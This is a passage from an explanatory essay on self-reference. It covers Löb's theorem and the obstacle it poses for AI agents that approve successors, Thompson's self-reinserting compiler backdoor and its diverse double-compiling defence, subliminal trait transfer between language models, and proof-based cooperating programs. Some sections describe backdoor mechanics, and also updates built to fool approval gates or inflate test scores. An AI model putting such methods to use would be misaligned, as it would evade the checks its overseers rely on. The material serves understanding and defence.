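3. But all the sentences after Sₙ₊₁ are untrue as well, which is just what Sₙ₊₁ claims. So Sₙ₊₁ is true, which contradicts line 2.
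4. So no sentence in the queue is true.
5. Then all the sentences after S₁ are untrue, which is what S₁ claims. So S₁ is true, which contradicts line 4.

Each sentence in Yablo's infinite sequence is about later ones only, so none is about itself, even indirectly. Priest argued in 1997 that the sequence is still circular. The T-schemas for any finite number of these sentences are consistent, and the contradiction appears only with all of them together. A finite proof therefore has to cover the whole sequence with one general formula, Y(x), equivalent to "for every k greater than x, the sentence Y(k) is untrue". Y occurs in its own definition, and the way to obtain such a formula in arithmetic is the diagonal lemma. Roy Sorensen replied that people may need a self-referential description to pick out the sequence, but that this doesn't make its sentences self-referential.

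Both descriptions of the construction are accurate, so the dispute is mostly about what should count as self-reference, and Halbach observes that settling it requires an account of that notion. If self-reference means that a sentence is about itself, Yablo's sentences are not self-referential, and a ban on self-reference would not exclude them. If it includes formulas like Y, a ban would block the paradox, but it would also rule out the diagonal lemma and, with it, Gödel's and Löb's theorems. Tarski's levels block the paradox under either definition, because each sentence in the queue would need a higher level than all the sentences after it, and levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on cannot go down forever.

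## Whether a reasoner can trust its own proofs

Anyone who accepts the axioms and rules of PA will accept a sentence once they have seen a PA proof of it. It seems just as reasonable to accept a sentence without seeing the proof if a reliable colleague reports having found one. So we naturally expect a reasoner who accepts a proof system to also accept the general statement "whatever this system proves is true".

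If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it cannot prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" (written □φ → φ) for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only when it already proves φ. A PA proof of "if PA proves the conjecture, then it is true" for an unsettled conjecture would therefore yield a proof of the conjecture itself. A stronger system has the same limitation, because Löb's theorem applies to it too.

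Mathematicians can accept this because they can believe that PA is sound without having a PA proof of it, but a program that acts only on what it can prove can't rely on an unproved belief.

### An agent that has to approve its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies what happens when a program of this kind considers building a new version of itself. It calls an agent "tiling" if its decision system approves building very similar agents, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, an agent has a goal G, such as "the reactor never overheats", and a proof system T that contains PA. The agent takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T of b → G, the statement that G is met if the agent does b.

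Suppose the agent could build a faster successor with the same goal, the same proof system and the same rule.

1. Before building it, the agent needs a T proof that whatever action b the successor performs, b → G.
2. The agent can read the successor's code, so T proves that the successor performs b only if T proves b → G. That gives □(b → G).
3. To get from □(b → G) to b → G, the agent needs T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b open to the successor.
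4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves b → G. The agent would have to prove in advance that every action open to the successor is safe, including draining the coolant.

This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. The successor is a copy that would act on exactly the same proofs as the original agent, so the successor isn't at fault. The original agent accepts b when it has the proof itself, but a guarantee that its successor will do b only if it has such a proof isn't enough.

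The agent could avoid this problem by working out exactly what its successor will do and proving that those actions are safe, but an agent that can do this hardly needs a cleverer successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", which requires that trust be possible even when the agent cannot predict what its successor will do.

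### Three generations

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let PA₁ be PA plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ". Let PA₂ be PA₁ plus the corresponding axioms for PA₁. PA is sound, so all the new axioms are true and both systems are sound.

| Generation | Proof system | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | PA₂ | those that use PA₁ |
| Second | PA₁ | those that use PA |
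| Third | PA | only those that use something weaker than PA |

At step 3, the first agent needs "if PA₁ proves b → G, then b → G", which is an axiom of PA₂. The second agent needs the same statement about PA and has it as an axiom of PA₁. The third agent has no such axiom about PA.

Designers who want a hundred approvals can start with PA₁₀₀, but they have to choose the number before the first agent runs. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, the opposite of what designers want from self-improvement. Replacing the hierarchy with a single axiom, "this system, including this axiom, proves only truths", would make the system inconsistent by Löb's theorem, even though the diagonal lemma makes it possible to write axioms to this effect.

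### The button that nobody presses

Another possible repair is an infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which proves that the next is sound. Löb's theorem doesn't immediately rule this out, because no system has to prove its own soundness. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a consistent sequence of this kind, but its systems are unsound, and the procrastination paradox explains why.

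Suppose somebody has to press a button at least once, on any day. A different agent is on duty each day, and the agent on day n uses Tₙ. That agent presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will press it. The reason for this rule is that pressing now gains nothing if someone else will do it later. But Tₙ supports the following argument.

1. The agent on day n + 1 either presses the button or doesn't.
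2. If it does, a later agent presses the button.
3. If it doesn't, then by its rule Tₙ₊₁ proves that an agent after day n + 1 will press it. Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so one will.
4. Either way, a later agent presses the button.

So Tₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, and the agent on day n does not press it. The same happens on every other day, and nobody ever presses the button, even though every system in the sequence proves that somebody will. The argument requires only that each system trust the next, so every endless chain of this kind proves a falsehood.

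The systems can still be consistent. For any particular day, Tₙ can prove that the agent on duty doesn't press the button, but it doesn't prove the general statement that nobody ever does. PA with the added axiom ¬G, where G is Gödel's sentence, behaves the same way.

The paradox requires infinitely many days, which real agents don't have. With a deadline, the agent on the last day cannot prove that a later one will press the button, so it presses the button itself. I don't think anyone expects a real machine to procrastinate forever for this reason, but the paradox is still a useful test. An agent shouldn't rely on a proof that a task will eventually get done if the system also proves this when it is false. According to the abstract of *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, naive designs in one logical model either allow an agent to put off an important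 task forever or fail to justify even obviously safe rewrites.

### A chain that works for "never"

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoids the dilemma by asking for less trust. The construction, which is joint work with Paul Christiano, uses ZFC, the standard system of set theory, which is much stronger than PA. Each Tₙ is PA plus one axiom:

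*if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.*

If ZFC is consistent, then PA can prove by calculation that the particular number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The consistency of these systems is less obvious. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent, and let n be the first number that codes a proof of a contradiction. Then the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing, so Tₙ proves the same theorems as PA. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these systems are consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it was, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC can do this only if it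 is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too, and the consistency of the later systems follows.

When the goal is that X never happens, an agent can rely on its successor's proofs if it knows the successor's system is consistent. If the claim "X never happens" is false, X happens at a particular moment, and a calculation can confirm it, at least if the world is computable. A system that proved the false claim would therefore be inconsistent. Consistency isn't enough for "X eventually happens", the kind of claim that misled the agents with the button.

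Each system in Fallenstein's chain still proves slightly less than the one before. But from some point on, they all have the same strength by a standard measure, so the loss doesn't accumulate as it does in going from PA₂ to PA.

### Giving up certainty

Löb's theorem is about proof, so another approach is to have agents reason with probabilities. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where much of this work took place, announced a result by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a system like PA cannot define its own truth. The four researchers assigned a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P, and required that if P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, then the sentence "P(φ)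 lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1. They proved that a coherent assignment of this kind exists.

A relative of the liar sentence shows how the loophole works. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "P(D) is less than 1". If P(D) were less than 1, that fact would have probability 1, and so would D, which is a contradiction. So P(D) is exactly 1, and D is false. P gives probability 1 to "P(D) is greater than 0.999", and likewise for any number of nines, but it also gives probability 1 to "P(D) is less than 1". P is therefore wrong about P(D), but by less than any positive fraction. A reasoner with these probabilities knows them to any finite precision, but not exactly.

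The result also gives no way to compute such probabilities, only a proof that they exist. It doesn't rule out procrastination either, since an endless line of agents that use these probabilities can still leave the button unpressed.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, gave an algorithm that can, in principle, be run. It treats probabilities as market prices, which it updates every day. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. They call the algorithm a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently makes unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

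A good deal of self-trust follows from this one condition. A logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, because a trader could otherwise profit from the difference. It also learns to trust that PA has no short contradictions, where "short" can mean up to f(n) symbols for any computable function f, however fast it grows. As n increases, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1. An algorithm that assumed every theory consistent until refuted could do this too, but logical inductors also learn in good time to distrust inconsistent theories, even when the shortest contradiction is very long.

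The inductor's probability that PA is consistent in general settles strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They acknowledge that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and that it doesn't make decisions.

Demski and colleagues study decisions by agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Their first agent chooses a plan at the start that covers every situation it might meet. If a plan's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, every plan in which the agent rewrites itself has an equally good alternative in which it doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that makes all its decisions at once has no later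 self to trust.

Their second agent decides on each action when the time comes, so it might fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice will probably be red, it picks red and misses the better prize. A theorem that this agent won't want to rewrite itself has to assume that such cases don't arise, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Using probabilities therefore avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but it doesn't by itself explain why an agent should expect its future decisions to be good.

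### Keeping trust outside the system

Another response is that an agent doesn't have to prove its own soundness. Mathematicians use PA because they believe it is sound, and that belief is about what the symbols mean, so it doesn't have to be a theorem of PA. On this view, an agent can likewise believe that its proof system is sound, and so trust any proof in that system, whoever finds it.

This works well when the successor only finds proofs. The first agent can check each proof itself before anyone acts on it, without assuming anything about the successor. But the Löbian obstacle is about successors that act on their own, perhaps far away or too quickly for anyone to check.

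In such cases, the belief has to change what the agent does. Suppose the agent's new rule is to approve a successor if PA proves that PA will have proved each of the successor's actions safe. The agent can then approve a successor that acts on PA proofs, but that successor uses the old rule. To approve a successor that uses the new rule, the agent would need another rule that accepts "PA proves that PA proves it safe", and so on. This is the same regress, but in the rules for acting instead of the axioms. Still, the reply does describe human designers, who can believe that PA is sound and build the first agent on that basis.

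### Logics of knowledge and belief

Logicians have built the natural expectation into standard models of rational agents. In these models, Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". The most common logic of knowledge has the axiom Kφ → φ, which means that whatever the agent knows is true. In a system that Kraus and Lehmann published in 1988, the agent believes that each of its beliefs is true, or B(Bφ → φ).

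Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that these logics of knowledge and belief break down when agents can consider sentences about their own knowledge. The logics include positive introspection, the principle that an agent who knows something knows that they know it, and likewise for belief. This principle corresponds to Fact 3 in the proof of Löb's theorem, and the other two facts hold too. If there is also a sentence Ψ equivalent to "if the agent knows Ψ, then φ", then Löb's argument shows that the agent knows φ, for any φ.

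The logics are consistent without sentences like Ψ. Ahrenbach argues that people can understand such sentences, so a logic of human-like knowledge should include them. That seems right to me, but a second argument, which appeals to common knowledge, is weaker. Logicians define common knowledge circularly: φ is common knowledge if φ is true and everybody knows that φ is common knowledge. They have consistent systems with this definition, so allowing it doesn't automatically allow Ψ.

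Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop positive introspection, which blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. For knowledge, however, a contradiction remains, because the new logics keep the axiom Kφ → φ and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. The contradiction follows from applying these to a sentence D that is equivalent to "the agent does not know D".

1. KD → D, by the axiom.
2. D → ¬KD, by the definition of D.
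3. So KD → ¬KD, and therefore ¬KD.
4. So D, by the definition of D again.
5. D is now a theorem, so KD, which contradicts line 3.

The philosopher Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963, and it doesn't use introspection. So Ahrenbach's logics are safe from Löb's theorem, but not from the self-referential sentences they were meant to handle. The argument doesn't affect belief, because the new logics have no axiom that beliefs are true. But without some such principle, an agent has no reason to trust a successor's beliefs.

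### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, doubted that Löb's theorem was a real obstacle for AI. In an online exchange with Benja Fallenstein, he pointed out that people predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly reliably without running into the theorem, and asked why AI should be different. Researchers also manage to verify software, even though no procedure can decide every question about every program, because they choose programs that are easy to reason about. An AI could likewise choose successors that are easy to reason about. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list which groups might lead to which others, and check the list mechanically.

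Fallenstein replied that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. One can check a program's behaviour in detail only if one understands the program. If each AI in a series designs the next, nobody at the start can understand the millionth, because its design will use principles not yet discovered. The only available argument is the general one that each AI builds only successors it has proved safe, so all of them are safe. People use this reasoning when they conclude that an AI that demands proofs will be safe, and Fallenstein wanted the AI to be able to use it too.

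They also disagreed about how much confidence is necessary. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine being a computer emulation of himself that makes billions of small changes to its own mind. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its values, a billion changes would corrupt them about a thousand times. Fallenstein concluded that the emulation would either end up with different values or stop long before the billionth change. Formally verified proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach the necessary confidence for most of the changes. Steinhardt thought there was probably a safe enough form of reasoning that was closer to the human kind, which Fallenstein considered possible but unlikely. Neither had a demonstration, and I think their disagreement depends far more on whether such reasoning exists than on Löb's theorem.

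Recent work on self-improving AI has mostly given up on exact self-trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Löbian obstacle and settles for approximate trust in successors over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) studies automatic gates that accept or reject each proposed update to an agent, and proves that no gate can accept all the improvements and nothing else. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the gate is wrong either way. The result also holds for gates that make random choices with a limited chance of error.

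A gate that accepts an update only when a sound system proves it is an improvement never accepts a bad update, but it rejects some good ones. Löb's theorem implies a separate limit, which is that the gate can reject a good successor only because the successor relies on the same gate.

Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by testing a limited number of proposals for a limited time, but the guarantee covers only the test score. They construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the agent's true performance.

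Today's AI systems are trained neural networks that don't choose actions by searching for proofs. Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, so it doesn't prevent a network from trusting its successor, whether or not that trust is justified. Developers typically decide whether to accept an update using tests, automated reviewers or reward models, which are networks trained to score behaviour. These can be wrong, but for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. The Löbian obstacle would become a practical problem if developers let an AI replace itself whenever it could prove the replacement safe, and the replacement worked under the same rule.

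## Compilers that pass on a hidden change to themselves

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Binaries are very hard to read, so people read the source code to find out what a program does. According to David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), many security reviews assume that the source accurately represents what runs. Reviewers who doubt that a binary came from its published source can compile the source themselves and use the result.

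Reading all of a program's source code and compiling it oneself isn't enough to know what the program does, though people intuitively expect it to be. The binary depends on the compiler as well as on the source. Reading the compiler's source too doesn't solve the problem, because the compiler is itself a binary produced by a compiler, often an earlier copy of the same one.

### Thompson's three stages

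Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how to exploit this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The lecture builds up the attack in three stages.

The first stage is a quine. Thompson notes that another program can easily write a quine, and that a quine can carry any amount of extra material, much as von Neumann's self-reproducing machine could carry an additional device.

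The second stage is about what a compiler can "learn". In C, `\n` inside a piece of text stands for the character that starts a new line, and a C compiler has to translate it into that character's number, which is usually 10. The C compiler is itself a C program, so its source can do this with a line like the following, where `c` is the letter after the backslash:

```c
if (c == 'n') return '\n';
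```

This line doesn't contain the number 10. The existing compiler binary supplies it when it translates `'\n'`, so the new binary contains it too.

Now suppose a programmer wants to add `\v`, for the vertical tab. Writing `return '\v'` fails, because the existing compiler has no translation for `\v` and rejects the source. The programmer therefore looks up the number, which is 11, and writes

```c
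if (c == 'v') return 11;
```

After compiling this source and installing the result, the programmer can replace `11` with `'\v'`, which the new compiler accepts and translates as 11. From then on, each compiler binary passes the number 11 to the next, and no source file contains it. This isn't malicious, but it means a compiler's source can be correct and complete by normal standards and still leave out part of what the compiler does.

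In the third stage, Thompson used the same method to hide an attack on `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. He added code to the compiler that recognized a pattern in `login`'s source and produced a version of `login` that also accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this code, so he added a second pattern, which matched the compiler. The attack then takes four steps.

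1. Add both pieces of code to the compiler's source.
2. Compile this source with the normal compiler. The resulting binary contains both pieces.
3. Install that binary as the official compiler, and delete both pieces from the source.
4. Whenever somebody compiles the clean source, the installed compiler puts both pieces back.

Thompson needed a quine because the code for the second pattern has to insert a copy of itself. The quine also carries the change to `login`. The source code of both `login` and the compiler is now clean, so someone who reads it finds nothing wrong.

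### Where the idea came from, and the code itself

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this kind of attack ten years earlier, in a 1974 security review of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. They observed that a hidden change to a binary doesn't show up in source listings but normally disappears when somebody recompiles the program. A modified compiler could put it back each time. The Multics PL/I compiler was itself written in PL/I, so the change to the compiler could also survive when the compiler was recompiled. They considered the attack practical. Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report he couldn't identify, which his reference list gives only as "Unknown Air Force Document".

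Thompson's own code stayed private until 2023. That March he told an audience that he still had it and that nobody had ever asked for it. The programmer Russ Cox saw a video of the talk in September, asked for the code, and published it with notes. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) dates the code to June 1975 at the latest and reports that it consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The code reads the source line by line as ordinary text, though Cox had expected it to work on an internal representation deep inside the compiler. When it reaches a certain line of `login`, it adds a few instructions to the end of that line. It identifies the compiler by three lines of its source and inserts itself there. If a programmer asks the compiler to show its intermediate text, where the additions would be visible, the code does nothing.

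Cox ran the attack on a simulated 1970s Unix system. The table gives the size of each compiler binary that he produced.

| Source | Compiler used | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| with Thompson's changes | normal | 12,918 bytes |
| clean | normal | 10,724 bytes |
| clean | altered | 12,918 bytes |

The second and third rows start from the same source. After installing the altered compiler and recompiling everything from clean source, Cox could log in as the administrator with the password "codenih".

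Thompson also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. He arranged for them to copy the altered compiler, and they installed it. The first version of the code had a bug that added one byte to its stored text each time the compiler compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the compiler stopped reproducing the change, though Thompson isn't sure they ever realised what had been going on. They were lucky, because a more careful attacker would have tested for this bug. The story is usually told without this discovery, and Wheeler's dissertation reports that nobody ever detected the attack, but he later corrected this on *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

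### "Everyone knows that there's no defense"

Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Many people concluded that the attack was unbeatable. In January 2006, the security expert Bruce Schneier described the general opinion in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*: "everyone knows that there's no defense". Wheeler recalls that a lot of people were sure his project could not succeed.

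The pessimists argued, plausibly, that any tool that might reveal the hidden code is also a binary, so an attacker could have altered it too. Thompson's compiler tampered with the disassembler, the tool that turns a binary back into readable instructions. If the user writes a new checking tool, the suspect compiler has to compile it. Switching to a different compiler doesn't solve the problem, because the user would have to trust that one just as completely. Compiling the same source with two compilers and comparing the binaries doesn't work either, because even compilers that haven't been tampered with produce different machine instructions, and no general procedure can decide whether two different binaries behave alike.

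Any tool could be compromised, but that doesn't imply that all of them are, or that they are compromised in matching ways. Thompson's code could insert itself only where it found the lines it was written to match. To survive every check, an attacker has to anticipate every compiler a defender might use, including ones that don't exist yet.

### Compiling twice

Henry Spencer posted a few sentences online in 1998 suggesting a way to use this. Wheeler worked it out in detail and called it diverse double-compiling. The first compiler he tested was tcc, a small C compiler, which he checked with GCC, a much larger one.

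Suppose a user has the source of tcc and a tcc binary. The supplier claims to have made the binary by compiling this source with tcc, and the user wants to know whether that is true.

1. Compile tcc's source with GCC. The result is a working copy of tcc, which we can call the intermediate compiler. Its bytes are different from those of the supplier's binary, because GCC chose the instructions.
2. Compile tcc's source again, this time with the intermediate compiler.
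3. Compare the result with the supplier's binary, bit for bit.

If the supplier's claim is true, the two should be identical. Wheeler finds that people keep misunderstanding this and object that two different compilers never produce the same binary. The method doesn't require them to. If two different compilers compile a program that prints the result of 2 + 2, the binaries will differ, but both will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is a binary. The intermediate compiler and the supplier's tcc are different binaries of the same program, so they should produce the same output when they compile the same source.

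If the supplier's binary contains a change like Thompson's, it won't match the result of step 2. GCC has no code for inserting that change into tcc, so the intermediate compiler doesn't contain it and can't pass it on to the result of step 2.

Some compilers are built by a parent compiler with different source code, such as the previous version. In that case, step 1 is to compile the parent's source, and step 2 is unchanged.

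A match proves that the binary corresponds to its source, under a few assumptions:

- GCC, the computer and the comparison tool contain nothing that would alter this particular result.
- GCC translates every construct in tcc's source in the way that tcc's authors intended.
- tcc is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input.
- The user has the real source and the real binary.

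The first assumption requires only that GCC compile tcc's source correctly. GCC could still be slow, full of bugs or even malicious towards other programs. The defender can also choose the second compiler after the attack, repeat the check with several others, or write a simple one for the purpose. Cox adds that the user doesn't need to know which of the two compilers is suspect. If the results match, either both are clean or somebody has altered both in the same way, which is much less likely when they come from independent developers.

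A match doesn't prove that the source is harmless, because a backdoor written openly in the source will also be in both binaries. Somebody still has to read the source, but a match makes reading it useful again. Wheeler warns that an attacker can put the self-inserting code into the source of version 2 and remove it from version 3. If users compile version 3 with version 2, the attack survives, and a reviewer who reads only versions 1 and 3 won't find it. Checking every release is the safest defense.

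### What happened when Wheeler tried it

Neither tcc nor GCC passed at the first attempt, and neither failure had anything to do with an attack.

Wheeler traced the mismatch to two bugs in tcc 0.9.22. One made tcc mishandle certain small negative numbers, so it used six-byte instructions where three-byte ones would do. The programs still worked, but their bytes were different. The other bug affected a type of number that takes up 10 bytes but that tcc stores in 12. tcc never set the last two bytes, so they contained whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler worked around both bugs, the binaries matched exactly.

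For GCC, he used version 3.0.4 as the suspect and Intel's compiler icc 11.0 as the check. He had hoped to test the GCC binary that came with Fedora Linux, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it was built for anyone to recreate it, so he built his own. The mismatch this time came from GCC's build instructions, which were supposed to rebuild everything with the new compiler but copied one library from the previous stage. As a result, the finished GCC contained code produced by two different compilers. After he corrected the instructions, the results were identical.

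The third test used a compiler containing a real Trojan horse. The computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had written two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one that inserted hidden code into a login program and into itself. Both passed the standard test of compiling the clean source and reproducing themselves exactly. Wheeler's method, with the Lisp system clisp as the second compiler, produced a match for the correct compiler but not for the corrupted one. The differences between the binaries revealed the code that looked for the login program.

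The method caught the one planted attack, so the intuition that there's no defense was also wrong. But a mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack. It shows only that one of the assumptions is false, and in both real compilers the cause was an ordinary mistake that took a lot of work to find.

The method has had few practical uses since then. Developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, obtained identical binaries on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc. Wheeler believes this was the first public use of the method besides his own, but notes that different versions of GCC are not very independent. In *Proof of DDC* (2024), a comment on the news site LWN, a reader called crhodes cites an earlier example from 2014, when the Lisp system SBCL came out bit-for-bit identical whichever Lisp compiler built it.

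### Reproducible builds and very small seeds

Wheeler's method works only if compiling the same source twice gives the same binary. Build tools often put the time, the folder or the user's name into the binary, so the results can differ even though computers are deterministic. In Cox's demonstration, two altered compilers differed at first because each contained the name of its source file. A build that avoids such differences is called reproducible. By 2025, automated tests by Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, could reproduce more than nine in ten of its packages. Cox's colleagues on the Go language have published tools for rebuilding their compiler, and used them to verify a copy distributed with Ubuntu Linux without running Ubuntu.

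Reproducible builds can expose a supplier whose binary doesn't come from the published source, but on their own they don't expose Thompson's attack. This is because everyone who rebuilds a program with the same altered compiler gets the same altered binary. Cox's altered compiler, for example, reproduced itself perfectly.

Another approach is to avoid the loop in which a compiler compiles itself. Each version of Go's compiler can be built with an earlier one, back to version 1.4, whose source is in C, but the C compiler could still contain a hidden change. Some projects therefore start from a binary "seed" so small that a person can check every byte. A typical seed only converts typed pairs of digits into bytes. Programmers use it to build a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on through a simple C compiler to GCC.

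The seeds have become much smaller. The Linux distribution Guix once needed about 250 megabytes of ready-made binaries, and in 2023 the project announced a chain that begins with 357 bytes. Helsing's engineering blog post *Trusting trust* describes a similar chain for the package manager Nix that starts from 256 bytes. In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau published a C toolchain that starts from the Unix command shell, which has several independent implementations.

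These figures don't cover everything that must still be trusted. The seed runs on a processor and an operating system that were not built from it, and another program has to manage the build. Guix used a ready-made interpreter much larger than the seed for this. In Helsing's version, an ordinary compiler first builds Nix, Nix then runs the chain, and the last step rebuilds Nix with the tools the chain produced. Thompson had already warned that an attacker could make the change in the hardware instead of the compiler, and that it would be harder to find there. Wheeler thinks his method could in principle apply to chips, but checking that two chips are exactly equal is much harder than checking two files.

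### The xz backdoor was a different kind of attack

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, looked into why remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He found a backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years gaining trust within the project and had become one of its maintainers. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained binary code disguised as test data. The instructions for unpacking it and building it into the library were in the downloadable release archives but not in the public repository, where developers usually read the source.

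Reading the usual source files wasn't enough to find either the xz backdoor or the one in Thompson's compiler, so people sometimes mention them together. Recompiling clean source with Thompson's compiler brings the backdoor back, but the xz backdoor didn't copy itself, so recompiling clean source with the same compiler removed it. The defences therefore differ. Wheeler's method would not have helped with xz, because no compiler had been altered. Reproducible builds from the release archives would have reproduced the backdoor, but comparing the archives with the repository would have revealed the extra instructions.

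Most known attacks on software tools are of the simpler kind. In 2015 a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone apps, by one security firm's estimate. Rebuilding an app with the genuine Xcode removed the code. Wheeler repeats a programmer's story about an apparent exception, in which a former graduate student had altered a university's compiler so that it reinserted both its own changes and a backdoor in `login`. As Cox remarks, attackers today have far easier options than Thompson's method.

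### A comparison with training AI models

Training one AI model on another's output can also pass on something that nobody would notice by reading that output. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a language model told to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes started to prefer cats as well. As with Thompson's compiler, inspecting the visible material isn't enough, and common ancestry matters. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on another Qwen model's numbers named the cat as its favourite in 57 to 80% of its answers, against a few percent for a Llama model trained on the same numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skill at counting letters passed between two copies of a Qwen model but not to a Nemotron model.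 Using a second model from another family is therefore a partial check, a little like using the second compiler in Wheeler's method. It is only partial because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer even between models that began with different random weights. Thompson's clean source contains no trace of the backdoor, which passes from binary to binary, but the numbers do contain a trace of the trait, though people can't see it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that pushing a closely related model's internal activity towards the trait made the numbers easier for it to predict. The trait also includes no instructions for copying itself, and it can be weaker or stronger in the second model, while Thompson's change is either present or absent. And because training different models doesn't lead to identical weights, they can't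 be checked with a bit-for-bit comparison, as compilers can.

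## Programs that decide by reading each other's source code

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known example in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice, and score points as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 each | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
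| **You defect** | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns you one point more than cooperating. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, although they would each get 2 by both cooperating. If they play only once and have no reputation to protect, game theorists generally expect both to defect.

Open-source game theory is the study of games in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. The economists and mathematicians who first analyzed these games found a program that cooperates with itself and that no opponent can exploit. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

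```
CliqueBot, reading an opponent X:
    if X's source code is identical to CliqueBot's: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

CliqueBot can compare its opponent's source code with its own for the same reason that a quine can print itself. Two CliqueBots get 2 points each. A player who submits a different program against a CliqueBot gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

CliqueBot compares text and ignores behaviour, so if somebody adds a comment to one copy or translates it into another programming language, both copies defect. A better program would cooperate with any program that cooperates back. It could try to check this by running its opponent's code, but two programs that both do this would simulate each other forever.

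*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for proofs instead, including DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

```
DUPOC(k), reading an opponent X:
    search all texts of up to k characters for a proof
        that X cooperates with DUPOC(k)
    if the search finds one: cooperate
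    otherwise: defect

CUPOD(k), reading an opponent X:
    search all texts of up to k characters for a proof
        that X defects against CUPOD(k)
    if the search finds one: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

The limit k on proof length can change the result. The program DefectBot ignores its opponent and always defects. CUPOD(10) cooperates with it and gets nothing, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds such a proof and defects too.

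### What do two DUPOCs do?

Suppose that k is very large and that DUPOC(k) plays against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other one will. (Readers who haven't seen the answer may want to guess before going on.)

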